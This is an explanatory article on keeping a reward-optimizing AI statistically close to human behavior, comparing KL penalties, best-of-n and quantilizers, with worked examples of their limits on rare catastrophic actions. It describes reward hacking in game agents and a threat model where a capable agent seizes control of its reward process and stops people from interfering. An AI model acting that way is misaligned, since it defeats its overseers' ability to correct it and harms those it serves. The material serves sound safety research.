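# Anchoring AI to human behavior: errors on rare actions and heavy-tailed reward errors

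## Optimizing a flawed reward while staying close to human behavior

Anchoring an AI to human behavior means training it to earn a high score while limiting how far its behavior may depart, statistically, from what people would do. Developers want this limit because the score never quite matches what they care about, and a system that pursues it hard enough tends to find ways to score well that they would reject. The limit should keep such behavior rare, but it may fail for two reasons. First, the system learns human behavior from data, which contain little information about actions people almost never take. Second, the score may contain errors so extreme (heavy-tailed, in statistical terms) that a tiny departure from human behavior can raise it without limit.

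### How a reward goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the reply, so the policy is a probability distribution over possible replies to each prompt.

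A programmer can write the reward for a video game by hand, but even then it can misfire. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe an agent in a racing game that ran up a high score without completing the course. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so chatbot developers learn a reward from people's judgments. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Annotators choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. Under the standard statistical model, a gap of 2 means that annotators prefer the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time.

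These comparisons cover a tiny share of the replies that a language model could write, and they come from annotators who disagree with one another and have biases of their own. Everywhere else the reward model extrapolates. So three quantities need separate names. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. True utility is how good an outcome really is by the designers' own standard. The reward error is the difference:

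proxy reward = true utility + reward error

On typical replies, the errors may be small and may roughly cancel, but optimization selects the replies with the highest proxy reward, which are not typical. If a thousand replies are equally good, the one with the highest proxy reward is the one with the largest error in its favor. If the replies also differ in quality, picking the top score selects partly for quality and partly for error. A harder search can reach more unusual errors.

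In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Gao's team built a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that agreed with it closely on the starting model's outputs, then optimized the proxy. The real reward rose at first, then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

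A chatbot that overoptimizes its reward becomes worse at its job. Cohen and colleagues consider a more serious case, in which an agent acts in the real world and can plan well. Such an agent could secure the highest possible reward by taking control of the process that determines its reward and stopping people who might interfere. If only strategies of this kind permanently achieve near-maximal reward, then optimizing the reward successfully is dangerous.

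### The case for a human anchor

Designers could try to list every catastrophic action and forbid it, but they would have to think of them all. The appeal of a human anchor is that it seems to make the list unnecessary. The argument has four steps:

1. Humans rarely act catastrophically.
2. A model trained on human behavior acts as humans do, so it too rarely acts catastrophically.
3. An AI held close to that model stays close to humans.
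4. So the AI rarely acts catastrophically, even while it pursues a flawed reward.

The argument concerns three distinct probability distributions over actions. The trusted distribution gives the true probability of each action by the humans being imitated. Nobody has direct access to it, so developers train a reference model to approximate it from a finite record of what people did. The anchored policy is the behavior that results from training an AI to pursue the proxy reward while staying close to the reference model, without ever comparing the policy with the humans themselves.

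"Trusted" here means only that the humans can be relied on to avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear. Cohen and colleagues do not assume that the humans are wise or kind. They also acknowledge that the anchor rules out the best policies along with the worst. An AI confined to roughly human conduct gives up some of what a more capable system could achieve.

### Probability ratios and KL divergence

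The simplest ingredient in a measure of closeness is the probability ratio, which is how many times as likely an action is under one distribution as under another. Suppose an AI that looks after a company's server finds the disk full and can either ask the administrator or delete the backups. The reference model asks with probability 0.99 and deletes with probability 0.01, while the anchored policy asks with probability 0.90 and deletes with probability 0.10. The ratio of the anchored policy's probability to the reference model's is 10 for deleting and about 0.91 for asking.

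The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, taken over what the first distribution does:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all actions x of P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the server, the divergence of the anchored policy from the reference model is

0.10 · ln(10) + 0.90 · ln(0.91) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats.

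A KL divergence of zero means that the two distributions are identical. If a policy always performs one particular action to which the reference model gives probability p, its divergence is ln(1/p). Deleting the backups every time would give a divergence of about 4.6 nats, and always doing something that the reference model does once in 22,000 tries would give about 10 nats. When an AI takes many actions in a row, as a language model does in writing one word fragment after another, the divergence for the whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences of the separate choices. A KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference model that the anchored policy is allowed, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers a single choice or a whole task.

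KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, because it changes when its arguments trade places. With the reference model first and the anchored policy second, the same figures give

0.01 · ln(0.1) + 0.99 · ln(1.1) ≈ −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071 nats,

about half as much. The average now runs over what the reference model does, and the reference model seldom deletes anything, so the tenfold disagreement about deletion hardly counts.

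The gap can be far wider than a factor of two. Suppose human administrators never delete the backups. The divergence of the trusted distribution from the reference model is then ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so by this measure the model is an excellent imitation. In the opposite order, the divergence is infinite because the model sometimes deletes the backups.

Developers train a reference model by raising the probability it assigns to what people actually did. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of KL(trusted‖reference), because the two quantities differ only by a constant that no model can change. In the example, the model's mistaken 1% on deletion adds only about 0.01 nats per decision, so training does little to remove it. The anchor then limits KL(anchored‖reference). But the conclusion of the four-step argument requires a limit on KL(anchored‖trusted), which small values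 of the other two divergences don't provide. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome case, much like the server example, in which an AI that copies the reference model exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the humans. To infer that an AI close to the model is also close to humans, we therefore need a further assumption about how the model errs.

### KL penalties and best-of-n

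Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots out of text predictors, puts the anchor into the training objective. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example replies, and Liu and colleagues note that this fine-tuned model typically serves as the reference. They then train the policy to maximize

average proxy reward − β · KL(anchored‖reference),

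where β sets the strength of the penalty. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which turns the penalty into something like a budget. The optimum has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives: the anchored policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e raised to the power of its proxy reward divided by β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.5 and the reference model finds two replies equally likely, a reply that scores one point higher than the other becomes about 7.4 times as likely. A reply that the reference model never produces stays at zero, whatever its reward.

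*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization changes the average of any trait of the replies in proportion to the trait's covariance, under the reference model, with the exponential of the reward in the formula above. If the reward error varies and is independent of true utility, its covariance with that exponential is positive, because the error is part of the reward. The anchored policy then has more reward error, on average, than the reference model at every penalty strength. By the same reasoning, it also has more true utility on average, if utility varies too. A stronger penalty limits both increases, not only the increase in error.

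Best-of-n has a similar effect without any further training of the policy. The reference model writes n replies to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest proxy reward. No reply can become more than n times likelier than it was under the reference model, because it has only n chances to be sampled. The KL divergence is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 replies and 5.9 nats for 1,000. Best-of-n therefore limits optimization tightly, and it takes little compute when n is small. It is closely related to the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of the reference model's actions ranked by proxy reward. Moving far from the reference model takes a lot of compute, because each further nat multiplies the number of replies by almost three, and reinforcement learning can move the policy much further.

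### KL terms in the training of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized to a purely predictive model. That changed with reasoning models, which developers train largely on problems with checkable answers. Many use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO's original objective includes a KL penalty toward a reference model, but several developers have removed it. The Allen Institute for AI did so for *Olmo 3* (2025), calling the removal common practice, and reported neither overoptimization nor unstable training as a result. The developers of *GLM-5* (2026) dropped the penalty from reasoning training to speed up improvement. *Learning When to Think* (2026) argues that the penalty stabilizes ordinary RLHF but also discourages the exploration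 through which a model finds new ways of reasoning. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) was trained without the penalty because a reference model would not fit in the memory of two graphics processors alongside the policy.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) still uses a KL penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that mathematics can work better with a weak penalty or none. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task. But the penalty in those experiments tied the policy to a recent snapshot of itself. This kind of penalty stabilizes each training step but doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total, so it offers none of the protection that the four-step argument describes.

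These developers report no overoptimization, which is reassuring about the rewards they used. A checker that marks an arithmetic answer right or wrong leaves less room for error than a learned judge of quality, and the GLM-5 developers regard one common type of learned reward model as easier to exploit. In any case, stable training runs are weak evidence about rare catastrophic actions, because such actions would hardly ever occur in them.

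KL divergence has meanwhile come back into use as a way to merge specialist models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained more than ten specialists by reinforcement learning, then trained a single student to minimize its KL divergence from them on text the student wrote. Nvidia used the same kind of objective for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) calls such a teacher a "self-anchor". For the Super model, this was a frozen copy of the student from the start of each stage, used for 5% of the prompts in the first stage and 10% in the second.

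The mathematics is the same as for the KL penalty, but the target is a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. If a specialist has learned to exploit a reward error, a model trained to stay close to it learns the exploit too. Even the checkpoints from before reinforcement learning no longer model only human behavior. Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Super on mathematical and scientific reasoning written by Kimi K3, another company's AI, so a penalty for moving away from that checkpoint would keep a policy close to an AI's behavior in those subjects.

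## What staying close guarantees, and what the guarantees assume

Even if the reference model matched human behavior exactly, an anchored policy could act worse than the humans do. It moves probability toward actions with high proxy reward, including some that people may almost always avoid. How much worse it can act depends on how we measure closeness. A cap on every action's probability ratio gives a simple and fairly strong guarantee, while a KL budget gives a much weaker one.

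### The quantilizer and its cost bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A quantilizer is an agent that ranks the available actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under the reference model reaches a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the reference model. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions the reference model might take.

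Take again the AI whose server has a full disk, now with five possible responses and q = 0.1:

| Action | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the administrator | 0.600 | 5 | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 0.250 | 6 | 0 |
| Move files to another disk | 0.100 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Clear temporary files | 0.049 | 8 | 0.49 |
| Delete the backups | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

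The top tenth includes all of the last two rows and half of the probability of moving files. Dividing these probabilities by 0.1 makes them sum to one. The chance of deleting the backups rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, whereas a maximizer would delete them every time.

Write R(a) for the reference probability of an action and P(a) for the quantilizer's. Then P(a) ≤ R(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, meaning the harm it does, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

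sum of P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · sum of R(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference model's. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example that choosing from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are costly or why. If we set the cost to 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, the same bound limits the probability of catastrophe.

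The proof requires that costs never be negative. Beneficial actions have negative costs, and a quantilizer may take them much less often than people do, or not at all. The inequality does not limit the resulting loss.

MIRI presents quantilization as a more precise version of satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, since a maximizer would easily clear the threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if humans rarely would. Similarly, a quantilizer with the goal of reducing cancer rates would be unlikely to spread another disease that kills people before they develop cancer.

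With a language model as the reference, an approximate quantilizer is about as easy to build as best-of-n. The developer samples many replies, scores them, and picks one at random from the top fraction instead of the single best. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry on a forum site, however, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

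Taylor also proved that a quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible for a given limit on worst-case expected cost, if the designers know only that costs are non-negative and average at most k under the reference model. If a policy makes some action t times as likely as the reference model does, all the cost might lie in that action, and the policy's expected cost would then be t · k. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest probability ratio. If the designers cap this ratio at 1/q, they get the most proxy reward by raising the actions with the highest proxy reward to the cap and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-n with n = 10 obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, so it can't earn more proxy reward on average than that quantilizer.

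The theorem does not specify which q the designers should use. Suppose the proxy in the server example is wrong only about deleting the backups, which it assigns a utility of 10 when the true utility is −90. The cost is then the reward error, which averages 0.1 under the reference model.

| q | Expected proxy reward | Expected reward error | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.6 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
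| 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 10 | −1.8 |
| 0.001 (maximization) | 10 | 100 | −90 |

The expected error reaches the full amount that Taylor's bound allows, because the proxy ranks the one disastrous action first. Moderate optimization improves the result, but strong optimization ruins it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly proves, in a more general setting, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the proxy contains a modest amount, an agent under tight enough constraints can still do better than one with no reward information.

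Designers who knew the average error k could choose q to maximize expected proxy reward minus k/q. If the best result were still worse than doing nothing, they should leave the agent switched off. But the theorem assumes that they know nothing about which actions are harmful, and in practice they usually know something. Quantilization is meant for dangers they did not anticipate. In the example, a rule against deleting backups would do better than any quantilizer.

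### When the proxy undervalues some actions

If the cost is the reward error, as in the example, Taylor's theorems assume that the proxy never undervalues an action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption but requires throughout that the proxy reward exceed true utility by at most k, on average over human demonstrations. So a teacher may leave something out of the reward, provided that the demonstrations show it.

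Suppose first that the proxy may overrate actions without limit but underrate them by at most c. Quantilizing still has the best worst-case guarantee, which is

expected true utility ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

At q = 0.1, the last term takes nine points off the guarantee for each point by which the proxy might underrate an action. This is because underrated actions can mask overrated ones. The demonstrations can look fine on average even though a few of the actions in them are much worse than the proxy suggests, and a quantilizer might choose those actions.

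The result changes if the proxy can overrate actions by at most c but underrate them without limit. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least the highest available proxy reward minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the demonstrations' average proxy reward minus k. No quantilizer in between has a higher guarantee than the better of these two. If the errors have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Every other policy takes some action more often than the humans do and another less often. Carey constructs errors that make the first action terrible and the second wonderful, in amounts that cancel out over the demonstrations.

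The case without limits is probably the most realistic one for an autonomous agent in the open world, because ordinary human actions can have enormous unforeseen consequences, good and bad. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. On a narrow task, it's easier to believe that the proxy leaves out possible harms but no large benefits.

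Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the proxy differed from the intended goal:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive a car out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded its position to the right at each moment. The reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward at the ankle. The agent leaned forward and fell over.
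- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and Carey stipulated that the designer did not want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The agent trapped it.

The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring of several hundred to several thousand human demonstrations. They achieved more true utility than the reinforcement learning agent in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, where human players who leaned forward tended to travel further. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

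Of the three games, only Video Pinball satisfies the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. The results are still consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the worst case and applies to an exact quantilizer. Carey's quantilizers learned only from samples of human play and used neural networks to approximate the top fraction of it. But the experiments suggest that quantilizing improves on maximizing more reliably than it improves on imitating.

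### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, apply the same idea to agents that observe a wrong reward in some states. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits when the robot stands in the shower, and gives the maximum reading. They first prove that no agent can do well without some assumption about the errors. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

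They then assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that at most a fraction s of the states are corrupt, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that high rewards are common: for any threshold d, at least a fraction 1 − d of the states have a true reward of d or more. Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least d, and stays in it. The share of corrupt states among its options is at most s/(1 − d), so its average true reward is at least

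d · (1 − s/(1 − d)).

This is largest at d = 1 − √s, where it equals (1 − √s)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 out of a maximum reward of 1. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can lose nearly all of that reward.

In a small test, Everitt and colleagues placed one corrupt tile on a grid of 25, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, alongside one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. A standard reinforcement learning agent settled on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. With four good tiles, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one good tile, it averaged 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 but only 0.05 at 0.8, the value the formula recommends for one corrupt tile in 25. The formula's recommendation depends on high rewards being common, but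 most tiles on this grid were worth 0.1. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected for an agent that makes one random choice and keeps to it.

The agent in this setup chooses evenly among states, so human behavior plays no part. The setup shows how much a quantilizer's results depend on the distribution it starts from. In another example by Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to a good state and many others all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that randomizes over actions almost always ends up in the corrupt state, while an agent that randomizes over states has an even chance of avoiding it. Anchoring to human behavior helps only if humans seldom do the things that the reward wrongly favors.

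### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

One objection to quantilizers is that they are no different from maximizers that can output only a few bits. Suppose a program generates random draws from the reference model in a fixed order. One of the first 1/q or so draws probably belongs to the top fraction q, and specifying its position takes about log2(1/q) bits, or 10 bits for q = 1/1,024. A maximizer limited to 10 bits of output would therefore do about as well as that quantilizer.

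The converse holds if the reference distribution favors strategies with short descriptions. A strategy that takes n bits to describe then has a probability of roughly 2^−n, so a quantilizer with q near that value can find it. The objector concludes that quantilization is a form of an older proposal to make AI safe by restricting what it can output, which AI safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

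The first half of this argument is correct, but it doesn't show that quantilizers are dangerous. The 10 bits select from a list of about a thousand things that humans might do. The second half works only if the reference distribution favors short computer programs, which human behavior does not. A command that starts a dangerous program may take few bits to write yet be one that no person would ever type. The objection does show that limiting the number of bits is not enough. Ten bits can select a very harmful action if the list contains one, so the safety of a quantilizer depends on its reference distribution.

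### What a KL budget allows

A KL penalty caps the average logarithm of the probability ratio and leaves the ratio for any single action free. In symbols, the optimal policy under such a penalty, already described in words, is

P*(a) = R(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where U(a) is the proxy reward, β the penalty strength and Z the rescaling factor. Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted distribution. To see why it is optimal, substitute it into the training objective, which for any policy P becomes

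average proxy reward − β · KL(P‖R) = β · ln Z − β · KL(P‖P*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when P equals P*. With a fixed KL budget instead of a penalty, the best policy has the same form, and β is chosen so that the policy uses the whole budget.

The tilted policy's probability ratio is exp(U(a)/β)/Z, which grows exponentially with the proxy reward. In the server example with β = 1, this policy deletes the backups 4.7% of the time, 47 times as often as the reference model, yet its KL divergence is only 0.71 nats. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 deletes the backups only 10 times as often as the reference model, but its divergence is 1.96 nats. The tilted policy is therefore much closer to human behavior as measured by KL divergence, even though it is nearly five times as likely as the quantilizer to take the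 one disastrous action.

For the worst case, consider any event that has probability p under the reference model and x under the anchored policy. Sorting all outcomes into "the event happened" and "it did not" can only lower the divergence, so

KL(P‖R) ≥ x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

A policy attains this minimum by changing how often the event happens and otherwise behaving like the reference model. Setting the right-hand side equal to the budget and solving for x gives the largest probability that the budget allows. A quantilizer with q = e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, has a divergence of 10 nats (slightly less if its cutoff splits an action), but it also caps every ratio at 22,000. The two kinds of limit allow very different things:

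| Probability under the reference model | Most that 10 nats of KL allows | Most that the quantilizer allows |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.0000022% |

If people cause an event a million times less often, the quantilizer's limit on its probability falls by a factor of a million, but the KL limit falls only by about half because it depends on the logarithm of p. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1%, the quantilizer requires that people cause it less than about once in 2 million decisions. A KL budget of 10 nats requires that they cause it less than once in 10^436.

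These are the highest probabilities that the budget permits, and optimization reaches them only if the reward favors the event strongly enough. For a tilted policy to raise a one-in-a-million event to 76%, the proxy reward must be about 15β higher for that event than for everything else. A bounded reward with a large β makes this impossible, but a KL budget alone does not.

A KL limit rules out anything that the reference model would never do. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A limit of 0.05 on that distance would let an AI put 5% of its probability on something no human ever does. They prove that under such a limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the AI stays close to the trusted distribution itself. Other measures,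 such as the chi-squared divergence, are stricter than KL but looser than a cap on every probability ratio.

### The premises of each guarantee

The quantilizer's cost bound and the KL bound on a single event hold however wrong the proxy reward is, because neither calculation uses it. But any improvement on human behavior has to come from the proxy's ranking of the actions. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that draws outputs from the reference model and accepts only those above a threshold of proxy reward, which amounts to quantilizing with a q that shrinks as the threshold rises. They assume that the reward error is independent of true utility. If extreme errors become rare faster than any exponential, and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual) and extreme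 values of true utility are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, expected true utility falls back to the reference model's average, even though the cost bound still holds. Almost every output that passes a very high threshold then does so because of an extreme error, so passing is little evidence of quality.

Both bounds also apply to only one decision at a time. An AI that quantilizes with q = 0.1 twice in a row can make some pairs of actions 100 times as likely, and MIRI lists repeated games as a situation that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly.

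A bound of 100 times the cost of human behavior is useful only if that cost is tiny and the designers have some way of knowing that it is. If rare disasters make up most of the cost, designers can learn little about it from the record of past behavior. Suppose people cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, and it does a billion units of harm. This adds one unit to the expected cost of every decision, but a record of a million decisions has a 99.9% chance of containing no such disaster. To be 95% confident that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause a disaster less than once in a million decisions, designers would need a record of about 300 million independent human decisions without one. The KL bound requires even more confidence about rare events because it allows the policy to amplify them much more.

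These guarantees compare the anchored policy with the reference model. Any conclusion about the humans also depends on the reference model's errors. A cap on ratios has an advantage here too, because ratios multiply. If the reference model never overstates the probability of an action by more than a factor of r, then a quantilizer built on it takes no action more than r/q times as often as people would. With r = 2 and q = 0.01, the factor is 200. KL divergences don't combine in this way. However, the bound depends on a limit on r, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

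## Where learned models of human behavior misjudge rare actions

A learned reference model can underestimate or overestimate how often humans take a rare action. Suppose that one administrator in 1,000 responds to a full disk by ordering more storage, but the model puts the probability at one in a billion. A policy that always ordered storage would have a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the model but only 6.9 nats from the humans. With a KL budget of 10 nats from the model, the policy can't always choose this sensible response. Now suppose that administrators delete the backups once in a billion times, but the model puts the probability at one in 1,000. A policy that always deleted them would be 6.9 nats from the model, which is within the budget, but 20.7 nats from the humans.

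Underestimating the probability of a rare human action mostly makes an AI less useful, while overestimating the probability of an action that people avoid makes it less safe. But underestimation could also be dangerous if the rare action is a precaution, such as stopping work to call for help.

### What training penalizes

For each action in the record, the training loss is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to that action. Suppose a model puts a share e of its probability on things that humans never do, and divides the rest correctly. Every human action then gets 1 − e times its true probability, so the average loss rises by −ln(1 − e), which is almost exactly e nats when e is small. If e is one in a million, the model loses a millionth of a nat. The errors in the storage and backup examples add these amounts:

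| How often people do it | Reference model's probability | Added loss per decision (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.0128 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| Never | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0010 |

A millionfold underestimate adds about 13 times as much loss as a millionfold overestimate. The loss grows without limit as the underestimate gets worse, but the loss from the overestimate would hardly change even if people never deleted the backups at all.

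Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that this asymmetry leads language models to put a little probability on every word, in case it appears, unless they have learned exactly which words can't come next. They therefore idealize a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. Even a mixture that is mostly noise may raise the loss only slightly. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) considers an image model that outputs pure noise 99% of the time and good images otherwise. Its loss is at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats, worse than the good model's, while the losses of different models on small photographs can differ by thousands of nats.

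Training does limit how often a model severely underestimates the probability of human responses. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define a model's coverage by how often a response drawn from the true distribution is at least N times more likely under that distribution than under the model. They prove that the probability of this is at most KL(trusted‖reference)/(ln N − 1). If the divergence is 0.5 nats for a whole response, the model underestimates at most 8.5% of human responses by a factor of 1,000 or more. They also prove that best-of-n needs good coverage to succeed, which helps explain why models trained this way are so useful as starting points. But the same 0.5 nats would let a model put up to 39% of its probability on responses that no human would give.

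Another of their examples shows that the loss is a poor measure of the harm. If people take an action once in a million times and it never appears in the record, the model that best fits the record gives it a probability of zero. The divergence of the trusted distribution from that model is then infinite, even though the model misses only a millionth of human behavior.

### Why two small divergences don't add up

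A policy can be close to a model that is itself close to humans and still be far from humans when closeness is measured by KL divergence. This is because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Cohen and colleagues show this with a two-outcome case in which the policy copies the reference model exactly. In coin terms, the trusted coin, which represents human behavior, never lands heads, and the reference coin lands heads with probability ε/2, where ε is any number between 0 and 1. KL(trusted‖reference) is then −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε, and the policy's divergence from the reference coin is zero. However small ε is, the policy's divergence from the trusted coin is infinite.

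The infinity arises because the trusted coin never lands heads. If people do everything occasionally, the divergence is finite but can still be large. An identity that follows directly from the definition of KL divergence shows where the excess comes from:

KL(anchored‖trusted) = KL(anchored‖reference) + average of ln(reference/trusted) over what the anchored policy does.

The anchor limits the first term on the right. The second term is the reference model's overestimation of how likely humans are to take the policy's actions, averaged over those actions on a logarithmic scale. For the policy that always deletes the backups, the two terms are 6.9 and 13.8 nats. Training the reference model also controls an average log ratio between the model's probabilities and the humans', but that average is over what people do, and people seldom delete backups. A policy that pursues reward takes different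 actions. If an action scores well and the model overestimates how often people take it, the policy will take it more often, and the second term will grow.

An unoptimized imitator has much less of this problem. If it puts a millionth of its probability on inhuman actions, it takes one about once in a million decisions. The error becomes serious when optimization multiplies that probability.

### What a finite record can establish

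More demonstrations would help, but only slowly. If people cause a disaster with probability p per decision, the probability that a million independent decisions contain none is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which is 5% when p is about 3 in a million. After a million decisions without a disaster, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the human rate is below about 3 in a million.

Suppose the true rate is at that limit and the reference model reproduces it perfectly. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could raise the rate to 3 in 1,000 per decision. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 decisions would be 95%. A policy with a KL budget of 10 nats could have an 82% chance of causing the disaster in a single decision.

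The human rate may be far lower. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event's probability is well below 1/n, a sample of size n almost always contains no instances, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. This hardly matters for ordinary imitation, but for a strongly optimized policy it may be the difference between a negligible risk and a likely disaster. The calculation also assumes independent decisions that resemble the ones the AI will face, so a million decisions by a few administrators in one company provide weaker evidence.

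People constantly do new things, so a good model has to reserve some probability for behavior it has not seen. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, puts the probability that the next item is new at roughly the share of items in the record that have appeared exactly once. For language, this share stays high even in very large samples. The record does not directly show which unseen behavior is human. Each demonstration raises the probability of the action it contains and lowers the probability of both the actions people rarely take and those they never take, so the model has to tell these apart by generalizing from similar cases.

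In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model that fits its training text well should produce false statements about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern it could generalize from, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. In their setting, every false birthday has a true probability of zero. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know," but it would then model the text poorly. Further training can reduce hallucinations, although Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests reward guessing.

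This lower bound shows that a model can put probability on wrong outputs even when its data don't contain them. The bound doesn't carry over directly to harmful acts, because whether people would commit a particular one is usually more predictable than a stranger's birthday.

### A test with known probabilities

Researchers can observe overestimation directly only if they know the true probabilities, which nobody knows for human language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) got around this in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* by using artificial languages. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model design, on 1.5 million English sentences and treated its output as the language to be learned. They could compute the exact probability of any sequence under this model, so they could check how well other models learned the language.

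The researchers trained GPT-2 models of several sizes, and an older kind of network called an LSTM, on a million sequences from the artificial language. For 500,000 new sequences, they then compared each sequence's probability in the language with the probability each model gave it. The models gave most of the sequences too little probability, and the error was worse for rarer ones. The medium GPT-2's error fell to almost zero on the training sequences after about five passes through the data, but not on new sequences.

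To test whether a lack of data explained the error, LeBrun and colleagues trained some models on 30 million sequences, with fresh ones in every round. The error shrank at first and then leveled off. GPT-2 models trained on ordinary English text before they learned the artificial language showed the same pattern.

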